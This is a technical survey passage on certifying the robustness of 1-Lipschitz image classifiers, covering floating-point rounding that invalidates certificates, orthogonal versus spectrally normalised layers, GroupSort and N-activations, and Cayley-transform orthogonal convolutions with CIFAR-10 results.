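The Dafny proof assumes that the network, too, calculates exactly. Real networks round at every step, and a function that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because two inputs can be as close as the format allows and still have outputs that differ by a full rounding step. Certificates usually have some slack because the Lipschitz bound overestimates how fast the scores change, and this slack might absorb the rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether it does.

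For all three networks from the Dafny experiments, he found pairs of inputs that refute a certificate from the verified program. In the usual 32-bit format, these false certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he found no false certificate for any test image. The search was not exhaustive, but the result makes sense because these networks have tiny rounding errors and most images pass the test by a wide margin.

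An attacker who controls the weights can exploit rounding to produce false certificates. Murray added one million to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the combined effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and added constants do not affect the Lipschitz bound. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes the finer details of the signal before the subtraction. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another valid image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued there),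 though the true counts for all three datasets may be higher.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because the rounding error does not shrink with the distance between inputs. Murray keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and calculates a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. The margin must exceed the combined effect of the input change and rounding. He also runs Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions, and includes a proven allowance for the rounding error. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that his counterexamples had refuted. It lost little certified robust accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant checked the theory, but these results come from a separate Python implementation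 that has not been formally verified.

Low precision makes the problem more pressing. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt, a recent family of 1-Lipschitz classifiers with up to billions of parameters, uses reduced precision so that maintaining its constraint during training takes less computation. Whether its layers have norm 1 therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as in the final certificate.

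## Why do orthogonal layers certify more than normalised ones?

The certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz classifier is its margin divided by √2, so the network certifies more if its scores separate as fast as the Lipschitz bound permits. Spectral normalisation sets only the largest singular value of a layer to 1. The layer can still shrink every other direction, and this shrinkage compounds with depth. An orthogonal layer shrinks no direction, but the network also needs activations that don't reintroduce the shrinkage.

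A single layer shows the difference. At the point (a, b), normalised M gives the scores 0.618(a + b) and 0.618b, so it predicts the first class wherever a is positive. The orthogonal matrix with rows (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707) gives the scores 0.707(a + b) and 0.707(b − a), so it makes the same predictions. At a point with a = 0.7, normalised M certifies a radius of 0.306, just as M did. The orthogonal matrix has a margin of 0.990 there and certifies 0.7, the full distance to the boundary. The certificate is exact for every orthogonal linear classifier, because the difference between two perpendicular rows of length 1 has length √2.

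### Gradient attenuation

Normalised M has singular values 1 and 0.382. Suppose we stack ten copies and put a rotation after each one, so that a vector whose length one copy preserves also keeps its length through the next. The stack has Lipschitz constant 1, but it shrinks vectors in the perpendicular direction to 0.382¹⁰ of their length, about 0.00007. If two classes differ mainly in that direction, almost none of the difference reaches the scores. Without the rotations, this is the earlier stack, whose constant is only about 0.08. Other rotations can only divide the loss differently between the two directions, because the product of the stack's two singular values is always 0.382¹⁰.

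Gradients also shrink during training, because backpropagation multiplies them by the transpose of each weight matrix, which has the same singular values. The gradient that would correct the weak directions therefore gets smaller on its way to the early layers. This is called gradient attenuation, and the remedy is gradient norm preservation, where backpropagation through a layer leaves the gradient's length unchanged.

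A square orthogonal matrix preserves lengths both forward and backward, but a non-square semi-orthogonal matrix W preserves them in only one direction. If W has fewer outputs than inputs, it preserves the length of every gradient g passed back through the layer, because ‖Wᵀg‖² = gᵀWWᵀg = ‖g‖². If W has more outputs than inputs, it preserves all lengths going forward but can shorten gradients going back.

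### What a gradient of length 1 requires

With two classes, the ideal score function is the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is negative on one side. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Brau and colleagues point out that a 1-Lipschitz score with a shorter gradient grows more slowly than this distance, so the certificate underestimates the distance.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that act on each number separately, never decrease and are 1-Lipschitz, such as ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. They proved that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

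The proof works backwards from the output. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of weight matrices and of diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the activations. No factor can lengthen a vector, so if the product has length 1, no factor may shorten it either. Let wᵢ be the weights of the last layer and dᵢ the slopes of the activations just before it, which lie between 0 and 1. The row of weights must have length 1 both before and after multiplication by the slopes, so

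Σ wᵢ²(1 − dᵢ²) = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each unit with a non-zero weight therefore has slope 1 at almost every input, so its activation only adds a constant. The last two linear layers then merge into one, and repeating the argument reduces the whole network to a single linear layer.

These networks cannot represent the absolute value function, because it has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and is not linear. The usual construction, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs one weight matrix to turn x into (x, −x) and another to add the two ReLU outputs. Both matrices have norm √2, so after normalisation the network computes |x|/2, which is half as steep as the bound allows.

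Most classifiers do not need a slope of exactly 1 everywhere, so the theorem alone does not show that ReLU is a bad choice in practice. Anil and colleagues therefore trained networks on MNIST with orthogonal weights, scaled so that the Lipschitz bound was 10. At the training images, the steepest local slope of the ReLU network was closer to 8. In unconstrained networks, almost no ReLU unit was active on more than 40% of the images. In the worst case among the constrained networks, about 10% of the units were active on every image, which made them linear on those images. Keeping the gradients large had made the networks less nonlinear.

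### Sorting instead of cutting off

GroupSort, the activation that Anil and colleagues propose, divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is known as MaxMin:

MaxMin(x, y) = (max(x, y), min(x, y)).

Near almost any input, GroupSort applies a fixed permutation to the numbers, so its matrix of local slopes is a permutation matrix. Permutation matrices are orthogonal, which makes GroupSort both 1-Lipschitz and gradient norm preserving. It is still nonlinear, because the permutation depends on the input. The theorem covers only activations that treat each number separately, so it does not apply to GroupSort.

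MaxMin can represent the absolute value without losing slope, using two weight matrices of norm 1. Multiplying x by the column (0.707, −0.707) and applying MaxMin gives (0.707|x|, −0.707|x|). Multiplying this by the row (0.707, −0.707) gives |x|. MaxMin can also replace ReLU, since the first entry of MaxMin(x, 0) is ReLU(x).

MaxMin folds the plane along the line x = y. It converts (x, y) to the coordinates (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, takes the absolute value of the second, and converts back. A fold keeps every small piece of the plane at its original size, but it can bring distant points together.

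Sorting larger groups adds no expressive power, because a series of MaxMin layers can sort any list by swapping pairs, but it can reduce the depth needed. Anil and colleagues tested this with pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance is exactly 1. This distance is the largest difference in average value that a 1-Lipschitz function can have between the two distributions, so a trained network's result shows how much of the permitted slope it uses. The ideal function was a cone. With 128 input dimensions and a depth of three, ReLU networks reached 0.51, MaxMin networks 0.87, and networks that sort the whole layer 1.00. With 512 dimensions, the values were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00. Networks that sort whole layers are often harder to train, though, and they had clearly higher error rates than MaxMin networks on MNIST classification.

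### Orthogonal and normalised weights in the same network

Spectral normalisation allows all singular values to equal 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens. They compared spectral normalisation with Björck orthonormalisation, an iterative method that moves a matrix towards the nearest one whose singular values all equal 1. They used both methods to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real images and images from a trained generator. Every 1-Lipschitz network gives a lower bound on this distance, so a higher estimate is better.

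| Activation | Weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Spectral normalisation | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| ReLU | Björck | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | Spectral normalisation | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| MaxMin | Björck | 2.16 | 2.08 |

Changing either the weights or the activation helps, but changing both helps most, more than doubling the estimate on MNIST. These networks had only three layers, so normalisation can considerably reduce the slope of even a shallow network.

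This evidence concerns slope rather than certified accuracy. On ordinary MNIST classification, MaxMin networks with the two kinds of weights had nearly the same test error, 1.25% and 1.26%. Orthogonality should matter more for certificates, because a correct label only requires the right class to score highest, while a large certified radius requires it to lead by a wide margin.

### Which functions can MaxMin networks approximate?

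Ordinary neural networks can approximate any continuous function, but the proofs allow weights of any size. Anil and colleagues proved a version for networks with constrained weights. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, with distances measured in the ℓp norm, MaxMin networks can approximate every real-valued 1-Lipschitz function as closely as one likes if the first weight matrix satisfies ‖W₁‖ₚ,∞ = 1 and all later ones satisfy ‖W‖∞ = 1.

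*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) defines ‖W‖₂,∞ as the largest single output W can produce from an input of length 1, which equals the length of W's longest row. ‖W‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. So for Euclidean distance, the theorem limits each row separately rather than limiting the spectral norm. Weight normalisation therefore satisfies the condition on the first layer, even though M still has a spectral norm of 1.307.

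The output is still 1-Lipschitz because every coordinate inside the network is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input. The first layer establishes this property. Maxima and minima preserve it, as do weighted sums if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. But the coordinates taken together may change by more than the input does.

To prove that the approximation is possible, Anil and colleagues show that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions:

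- For any two members, the family also contains their maximum and their minimum.
- For any two inputs, and any two values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, some member takes those values.

Running two networks in parallel and applying MaxMin to their outputs meets the first condition, and a linear function meets the second. To approximate a target function, one can then take minima of members that match it at pairs of points. This yields functions that are nowhere much higher than the target, and the maximum of finitely many of them gives the approximation.

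The side-by-side step of this proof fails for the spectral norm. Stacking two copies of the row (1, 0) gives a matrix of spectral norm 1.414, although each row has norm 1. Anil and colleagues left the spectral-norm case open, but in their experiments they had not yet found a 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate. The construction also needs more depth for more complicated functions. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that two layers are enough for ordinary networks, but that nobody had yet proved that any fixed depth is enough for Lipschitz ones.

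### Householder activations and N-activations

Singla, Singla and Feizi proposed a trainable relative of MaxMin in 2021. Their Householder activation uses a vector v of length 1 and reflects the points on one side of a plane:

σᵥ(z) = z if vᵀz > 0, and z − 2v(vᵀz) otherwise.

With v = (0.707, −0.707), this activation is MaxMin. In both cases it multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, so it preserves gradient lengths. Training can rotate the line between the two cases, but a rotation before and after MaxMin has the same effect, so the two activations can represent the same functions.

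Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a simple function that neither can represent if every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. Their N-function takes one number and has three straight pieces:

N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −½, −x for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½, and x − 1 for x ≥ ½.

The proof compares points that are far apart. MaxMin is an absolute value between two changes of coordinates. The network is linear up to the first absolute value that has any effect, so the coordinate which that absolute value acts on changes at some rate t ≠ 0 and crosses zero at some input x₀. Two inputs at equal distances on either side of x₀, a distance D apart, have the same absolute value in that coordinate. Taking the absolute value therefore reduces the squared distance between them to at most (1 − t²)D², and no later 1-Lipschitz layer can increase it. So the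 network's average slope between the two inputs is at most √(1 − t²), however large D is, whereas the average slope of the N-function approaches 1 as D grows.

A network can preserve every gradient and still shrink the distance between points that lie far apart. The same proof rules out every activation with two straight pieces, including ReLU and leaky ReLU. It covers only exact representation on the whole number line, so it does not settle whether MaxMin networks can approximate the N-function on a bounded interval, the kind of question Anil and colleagues left open. Prach and Lampert tested this by training three-layer networks on 1,000 points between −3 and 3. After 1,000 passes through the data, the MaxMin network's fit was still visibly poor.

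Their N-activation has two trainable thresholds. With p the smaller and q the larger, it is

x − 2p for x ≤ p, −x for p ≤ x ≤ q, and x − 2q for x ≥ q.

The N-activation's slope is always 1 or −1, so it preserves gradients. Setting both thresholds, p and q, to zero gives the identity, and moving p to minus infinity with q = 0 gives the absolute value. Networks with N-activations can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable that consists of finitely many straight pieces. For a function with k corners, a network of width 2 with k + 5 linear layers is enough. Prach and Lampert do not prove a similar result for functions of several variables, which image classifiers need.

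The extra expressive power of N-activations made little difference to certificates. They had the higher certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 (about 0.141) in seven of nine combinations of dataset and layer type, but no gap between the two activations exceeded 0.9 percentage points. The starting values of the thresholds mattered far more. For one layer type on CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy was 60.7% when the activations started as alternating absolute values and identities, which is MaxMin up to a rotation, and 51.2% when they all started as identities. Prach and Lampert conclude that something other than expressiveness may be limiting these networks.

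### ReLU in residual layers

ReLU can preserve gradients if it sits inside a suitable residual layer. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1,

and versions that subtract a smaller multiple. These layers are 1-Lipschitz. If W is a single row of length 1 and b is zero, the layer leaves the points on one side of a plane alone and reflects those on the other, so it is a Householder activation. The row (−0.707, 0.707) gives MaxMin.

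They proved that networks of such layers are dense in the scalar 1-Lipschitz functions on any closed and bounded set, meaning that a sufficiently wide and deep network can approximate any such function as closely as one likes. The networks start with a linear map (plus a constant vector) that lifts the input to a higher dimension, and they end by multiplying by a vector of length 1. These networks can also exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz function with finitely many straight pieces, including the N-function.

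This is consistent with both negative results, because the assumptions differ. Anil and colleagues' theorem concerns ReLU applied directly to the output of a norm-constrained layer, where the slope of each unit can only be 0 or 1. In the residual layer, the ReLU term is subtracted from x, so the slope in some direction can switch from 1 to −1. Prach and Lampert's proof covers MaxMin, but it assumes that every layer is 1-Lipschitz. Murari and colleagues place no limit on the lifting map and require only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz.

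The N-function shows how much this freedom matters. It can be written as

N(x) = max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1).

The lifting map turns x into the three numbers x + 1, −x and x − 1, and two MaxMin layers compute the output from them. This map has norm √3, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 1.732, although the true constant is 1. Dividing the map by its norm would reduce every slope of the output to 0.577.

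In practice, designers of these residual networks do limit the lifting map to norm 1, a case the density theorem does not cover. The argument about distant points also applies to this case. When two inputs lie far from zero on opposite sides, the layer multiplies their difference by approximately I − WᵀW, which shortens every vector that W does not send to zero. A network that keeps an average slope of 1 over long distances must therefore be linear, so it cannot equal the N-function on the whole line. Murari and colleagues leave open whether such networks can approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions on bounded sets.

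An unconstrained lifting map is also impractical, because someone must then prove that the finished network is 1-Lipschitz. Murari and colleagues therefore give a second construction, with a fixed width of d + 3 for inputs with d coordinates. It keeps a copy of the input in d coordinates and uses the other three to compute one linear piece at a time, compare it with an earlier result, and store the running maximum. The linear maps between the residual layers are not 1-Lipschitz, but limits on their rows ensure that the copy and each of the other three coordinates are 1-Lipschitz functions of the input, much as in the theorem of Anil and colleagues. The single output is therefore guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz, and the networks are still dense. Murari and colleagues report no experiments with this design.

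The theory is incomplete for classifiers with many classes, which output a vector. Murari and colleagues show that their first kind of network can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs if the network as a whole is not required to be 1-Lipschitz. But this family also contains networks that are not 1-Lipschitz. They leave for future work a version of the fixed-width result that guarantees the constraint for the whole output vector.

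The gap has a limited effect on certification. One can build a separate fixed-width network for each class, so that each score is 1-Lipschitz on its own. The difference between two scores can then shrink by at most twice the length of the perturbation, so the certified radius is margin/2 instead of margin/√2, a 29% reduction for the same margin.

### The limits of orthogonality

A classifier has to discard information. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the output has ten scores, so a linear classifier sends at least 3,062 independent directions to zero. Nonlinear networks have the same limit near any given image. Orthogonality ensures only that a layer preserves lengths along the directions it keeps, so the network still has to learn which directions are worth keeping.

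Layers whose singular values all equal 1 can also cancel each other out, even without a ReLU between them. The column (1, 0) turns x into (x, 0), and the row (0, 1) returns the second coordinate, which is always zero. Both matrices have Lipschitz constant 1, but their composition has constant 0. This cannot happen if no layer has more outputs than inputs and every activation preserves the length of gradients. Each score then has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, and the true constant is exactly 1. However, many networks do have layers with more outputs than inputs. Prach and Lampert's networks, for example, begin by adding channels of zeros to the image.

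Even when the true Lipschitz constant is 1, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. MaxMin itself, used as a classifier with two scores, is an example. At the input (1, 0) the scores are 1 and 0, and the certified radius is 0.707. But the first score is the maximum of the two inputs and the second is the minimum, so no perturbation can make the second class win. As the input crosses the line where its two coordinates are equal, the scores meet and then separate again without changing order. The certificate uses only a bound on how fast the scores change, which doesn't rule out a crossing.

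Layers don't have to be exactly orthogonal to give good certificates. In Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 experiments with MaxMin activations, convolutions designed to be orthogonal reached a certified robust accuracy of 62.3% at radius 36/255. Residual layers that are 1-Lipschitz but can shrink some directions reached 62.2%, and a rescaling method that makes layers only approximately orthogonal reached 60.6%. They did not test plain spectral normalisation.

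## How does the Cayley transform make a convolution orthogonal?

The Cayley transform turns any square matrix of freely trained numbers into an orthogonal matrix. Trockman and Kolter use it to build orthogonal convolutions. A circular convolution is orthogonal exactly when the small channel-by-channel matrix at each frequency preserves lengths, so they apply the transform to each of these matrices separately. The layer then stays orthogonal however training changes the underlying numbers. A map like this, from unconstrained parameters to weights that always satisfy a constraint, is called a parameterisation.

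### Why orthogonalising the kernel is not enough

A simpler idea is to flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and orthogonalise that matrix. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) calls this reshaped kernel orthogonalisation (RKO). It doesn't guarantee an orthogonal convolution. For example, RKO doesn't change the 3×3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/3, because its flattened row already has length 1. Yet convolving with this kernel triples a constant image. It also turns an image whose columns repeat the values 1, −1, 0 into zeros, because every window adds up to zero.

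The full matrix of the convolution has one row for each filter at each position. If the matrix is orthogonal, these rows are all perpendicular, including the rows for a filter and for the same filter shifted by one pixel. An orthogonal flattened kernel only guarantees that different filters are perpendicular at the same position. In the example, a filter and its shifted copy share six of their nine pixels, so their dot product is 6/9 instead of zero. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves that an orthogonal flattened kernel is necessary for an orthogonal convolution but not sufficient. The two conditions are equivalent if the window moves by its full width at each step, because the windows then don't overlap.

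The two-channel convolution that acts as M at frequency zero fails in the same way. The rows of its flattened kernel are already perpendicular, so RKO only rescales them to length 1. At every frequency, the small matrix then has singular values 1.307 and 0.541, the same as M after weight normalisation, so the layer is neither orthogonal nor 1-Lipschitz. Making it 1-Lipschitz also requires scaling the kernel down. Dividing by 3 is safe for every 3×3 kernel and leaves singular values of 0.436 and 0.180.

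Li and colleagues include this scaling, so their RKO networks have valid certificates, but training makes the shrinkage worse. By the end of training, many singular values in the layer they examined had moved to zero, both with RKO and with spectral normalisation. The object detector in *LipSSD* (2026) still applies RKO to every standard convolution, followed by a correction factor that makes the layer 1-Lipschitz.

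### From a skew-symmetric matrix to an orthogonal one

A matrix A is skew-symmetric if Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix B yields one through A = B − Bᵀ. The Cayley transform of A is

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The proof that this works rests on one fact, which is that Ay is perpendicular to y for every vector y. The number yᵀAy equals its own transpose, yᵀAᵀy, which is −yᵀAy, so it must be zero. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

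‖(I + A)y‖² = ‖y‖² + ‖Ay‖² = ‖(I − A)y‖².

Hence I + A never shortens a vector. It sends only the zero vector to zero, so it is always invertible. For any x, let y = (I + A)⁻¹x. Then x = (I + A)y and Qx = (I − A)y have the same length, so Q preserves the length of every vector and is therefore orthogonal.

For M, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the steps are:

- A = M − Mᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).
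- (I + A)⁻¹ has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5).
- Q has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

Q is a rotation by 90 degrees, so both of its singular values are 1, whereas spectral normalisation left M with singular values 1 and 0.382. But spectral normalisation only rescales M, while Q bears little resemblance to M, because the subtraction M − Mᵀ discards the diagonal and keeps only the difference between the two off-diagonal entries. M only supplies trainable numbers here, and its own effect on vectors is irrelevant.

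### The missing half turn

Every 2×2 skew-symmetric matrix has rows (0, a) and (−a, 0) for some number a, and its Cayley transform is a rotation by 2·arctan(a). The angle is 90 degrees for a = 1, 168.6 degrees for a = 10 and 178.9 degrees for a = 100. It approaches 180 degrees as a grows but never reaches it.

A half turn sends every vector x to −x, so it has the eigenvalue −1, which no Cayley transform of any size has. If Qx were −x, then with y defined as before, (I − A)y would equal −(I + A)y. This simplifies to 2y = 0, so x would be zero too. The same argument excludes reflections, such as the matrix that swaps two channels, which sends (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Cayley transforms can approximate a half turn but not a single reflection, because a reflection has determinant −1 and a Cayley transform always has determinant 1.

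Multiplying Q by a fixed diagonal matrix with entries of ±1 can produce the missing matrices. But the signs can't change gradually, so gradient descent can't learn them. Trockman and Kolter tried random signs and saw no improvement, which suggests that the missing matrices matter little in practice.

A more practical difficulty is that the angle responds unevenly to a. Raising a from 0 to 1 turns the output by 90 degrees, while raising it from 10 to 11 turns it by about one degree. Trockman and Kolter found that training became easier when they wrote the weights as

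W = g · V/‖V‖,

where V is a freely trained kernel, ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and g is a single trainable number. If V is M, whose length in this sense is √3, then g = 0 gives the identity, g = 1.73 gives the 90-degree rotation and g = 17.3 gives 168.6 degrees. A single parameter thus controls how far the layer departs from the identity. It has no effect on the layer's norm, which is 1 whatever g is.

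### One small inverse per frequency

Applying the Cayley transform to the full matrix of a convolution could mean inverting a matrix with tens of thousands of rows, so Trockman and Kolter work with the frequencies instead. For a layer with c input channels, c output channels and n by n pixels, their algorithm has five steps:

1. Pad the kernel with zeros to the size of the image, and take the Fourier transform of both. Each frequency now has a c by c matrix W and a vector x with c entries.
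2. At each frequency, compute A = W − W*, where W* is the transpose of W with every entry replaced by its complex conjugate. The result is skew-Hermitian, the complex counterpart of skew-symmetric.
3. Compute y = (I + A)⁻¹x.
4. Compute z = y − Ay, which equals (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹x.
5. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to all the vectors z together to get the output image.

The proof above also works for complex numbers, with a small change. The product y*Ay is now purely imaginary instead of zero, so it still adds nothing to the squared length. The Fourier transform also preserves lengths, so the whole layer preserves them.

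The output is real even though the intermediate steps use complex numbers. For a real kernel, the matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates of each other, and every step preserves this relationship. This also reduces computation because about half of the matrices determine the rest, so Trockman and Kolter's code processes only 544 frequencies for a 32×32 image instead of 1,024.

In the two-channel version of M, the upper-right entry of the matrix at each frequency is a complex number w of absolute value 1. The Cayley transform gives a matrix with −w in the upper right, the conjugate of w in the lower left and zeros on the diagonal. At frequency zero, where w = 1, this is the 90-degree rotation. In pixel space, the first output channel is minus the second input channel's value one pixel to the right, and the second output channel is the first input channel's value one pixel to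 the left. The layer only moves pixel values and flips the sign of half of them, so it preserves length.

That kernel stayed small, which is unusual. Consider a single channel on a long row of pixels and a convolution that outputs half of each pixel's right-hand neighbour. After the Cayley transform, the weights are 0.414 for the pixel itself, −0.586 for its right-hand neighbour, 0.586 for its left-hand neighbour and 0.243 for each pixel two steps away. Beyond that, each weight is 0.414 times the size of the one before it, so the weights never reach zero. Their squares add up to 1, as they must for an orthogonal layer. The inverse in step 3 spreads the kernel out. A 3×3 kernel of trained numbers therefore usually produces a layer whose actual kernel covers the whole image, although most of the weight may lie near the centre.

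Even after training, each of these layers must carry out a Fourier transform and its inverse to make a prediction because, as Brau and colleagues explain, an ordinary convolution with image-sized kernels would take too much computation. The small orthogonal matrices do not change once training ends, so one can store them and skip the matrix inversions.

### Unequal channels, strides and borders

Only a square matrix can be skew-symmetric, but layers often change the number of channels. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, Trockman and Kolter add columns of zeros to make its matrix square, apply the transform, and then drop the extra columns. The columns of an orthogonal matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the layer still preserves the length of its input. For a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, they do the same with the transposed matrix.

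They also found a formula that avoids inverting the larger, padded matrix. Suppose a tall matrix has a square top part U and a bottom part V, and let S = U − U* + V*V. The transform has (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹ at the top and −2V(I + S)⁻¹ at the bottom, so the matrix to invert is only as large as the smaller of the input and output channel counts. For example, the column (1, 0.5) has U = 1, V = 0.5 and S = 0.25, and the transform turns it into (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1.

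A convolution with a stride of 2 discards three quarters of its output positions, so it has no inverse to use in the transform. Trockman and Kolter first rearrange the image, turning each 2×2 block of pixels into one pixel with four times as many channels. This halves the height and width without losing information, and an ordinary Cayley layer can follow. The extra channels increase the computation. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, put the general increase at a factor of s⁶ for stride s, or 64 for a stride of 2, because orthogonalisation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of channels. The increase should be smaller for Cayley layers, since the rearranged image has only a quarter as many frequencies and the size of each inverse depends on the smaller of the input and output channel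 counts.

The convolution must also wrap around at the borders. Trockman and Kolter expect this to matter little if the subject is usually near the centre of the image. Wrapping makes the Fourier transform convenient, but Li and colleagues also argue that an orthogonal convolution with zero padding can only have a 1×1 kernel. In the example with shifted channels, a shift without wrapping would push one column of pixels off the edge, so the output would have a smaller norm than the input. Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet proved in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) that, with wrapping, orthogonal kernels exist for most architectures used in practice. The exception they name is skip connections with a stride.

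### Computing cost

The inversions take most of the computing time. Each of the n² frequencies needs an inverse that takes O(c³) time, so the layer takes O(n²c³). With 64 channels and 32 by 32 pixels, this is roughly 270 million operations. The inverses depend on the weights, not the images, so they are computed only once per batch. BCOP, an earlier method that builds an orthogonal kernel from very small orthogonal convolutions, takes only O(c³) time, as does RKO.

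These formulas don't predict running times well, because a graphics processor can invert many small matrices at once. Trockman and Kolter timed both methods on KWLarge, a convolutional network without residual connections that Kolter and Wong had used in earlier work on certified robustness. One pass through the training data took 9 seconds with Cayley layers and 21 seconds with BCOP. With three times as many channels per layer, the times were 32 and 136 seconds. Cayley layers were slower than BCOP on a wide residual network, whose layers combine many channels with larger images, taking 211 seconds compared with 109 for BCOP and 48 for plain convolutions.

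BCOP's advantage over Cayley layers grows with larger images. Boissin and colleagues measured a 34-layer residual network on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Compared with ordinary convolutions, Cayley layers took 4.27 times as long per training step and used 4.07 times as much memory, while BCOP took 2.85 times as long and used 1.84 times as much memory. At test time the factors were 4.94 for Cayley and 1.25 for BCOP, which produces an ordinary small kernel and needs no Fourier transform.

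### Results on CIFAR-10

Trockman and Kolter first checked that the layers are orthogonal in 32-bit arithmetic. They passed random inputs through layers of a residual network and divided each output's length by its input's length. For layers that keep or increase the number of channels, the ratio stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001, both before and after training. Random inputs do not test the worst case, but the proof covers that, so only rounding error needed checking. An error of 0.001% per layer is negligible compared with that of power iteration, which can be off by 5% or more.

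They then trained KWLarge with each type of layer, using MaxMin activations and a hinge loss, which penalises every image whose margin is below a target. Each figure is an average over five runs, and certified robust accuracy is measured at a radius of 36/255.

| Convolutional layer | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33 | 59.16 |
| BCOP | 75.11 | 58.29 |
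| RKO | 74.47 | 57.50 |
| Spectral normalisation | 71.69 | 55.71 |
| Cayley, Lipschitz bound 0.85 | 74.35 | 59.99 |

Spectral normalisation here means the strict version, which estimates the norm of the convolution itself. It trails the Cayley layers by 3.6 points of clean accuracy and 3.5 points of certified accuracy, as one would expect if small singular values weaken the signal. The Cayley layers lead BCOP by less than one point on both measures, and their results varied by about 0.4 points between runs.

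The training recipe had effects of a similar size. Li and colleagues had earlier reported 72.16% clean and 58.26% certified accuracy for BCOP on this network, so Trockman and Kolter's version gained three points of clean accuracy with almost no change in certified accuracy. Trockman and Kolter chose each method's learning rate by its accuracy on the test set, which may slightly inflate all their figures.

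The Cayley formula itself is apparently no better than other ways to orthogonalise a matrix. BCOP and RKO both use Björck's iterative method internally. When Trockman and Kolter replaced it with the Cayley transform, BCOP's accuracy fell to 74.35% clean and 57.94% certified, and RKO's to 73.92% and 57.48%. The Cayley layer's advantage must therefore come from applying the formula at every frequency of the convolution, which allows a much larger set of kernels.

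Tripling the width and using 5×5 kernels raised certified robust accuracy further, to 61.13% for the Cayley network and 60.55% for BCOP. Kernels of 7×7 and 9×9 did slightly worse than 5×5, although they add no computation to a Cayley layer. Making the network eight times as wide gave 61.03%, so more width alone no longer helped, at least with the same number of training passes.

Residual networks are the standard choice for ordinary image classification, but they did not improve certified accuracy. A likely reason is that each block stays 1-Lipschitz by taking a weighted average of its input and the output of its inner branch. The average of two vectors of equal length is shorter than either unless they point the same way. If the inner branch is the 90-degree rotation from M, a block that weights the two equally has both singular values equal to 0.707, and ten such blocks shrink every vector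 to 3% of its length. Li and colleagues had left residual connections out of their networks for this reason, arguing that a 1-Lipschitz residual block can preserve gradients only if all it does is add a constant.

### Is orthogonality the reason?

Trockman and Kolter doubted that orthogonality explains their results. RKO is not orthogonal, yet it came within two points of the Cayley layer on both measures. They suspected that the methods might just balance clean and certified accuracy differently. To test this, they changed each network's Lipschitz bound by multiplying its layers by constants, and compared the methods across a range of bounds. After rescaling, the four best methods were surprisingly similar. Trockman and Kolter suggested that the useful property may be precise control over the Lipschitz constant rather than orthogonality itself.

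Multiplying all scores by 0.85 changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii, so the effect of rescaling must arise during training. If the hinge loss keeps the same target margin while the scores can change only 85% as fast, meeting that target requires a radius about 18% larger. Trockman and Kolter found that raising the target in the loss also trades clean accuracy for robustness, so on this reading their "control over the constant" is another way to adjust the target radius.

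The table supports the doubt less strongly than the wording suggests. With a bound of 0.85, the Cayley network has almost the same clean accuracy as RKO with a bound of 1, and its certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher. RKO might close this gap with a different bound.

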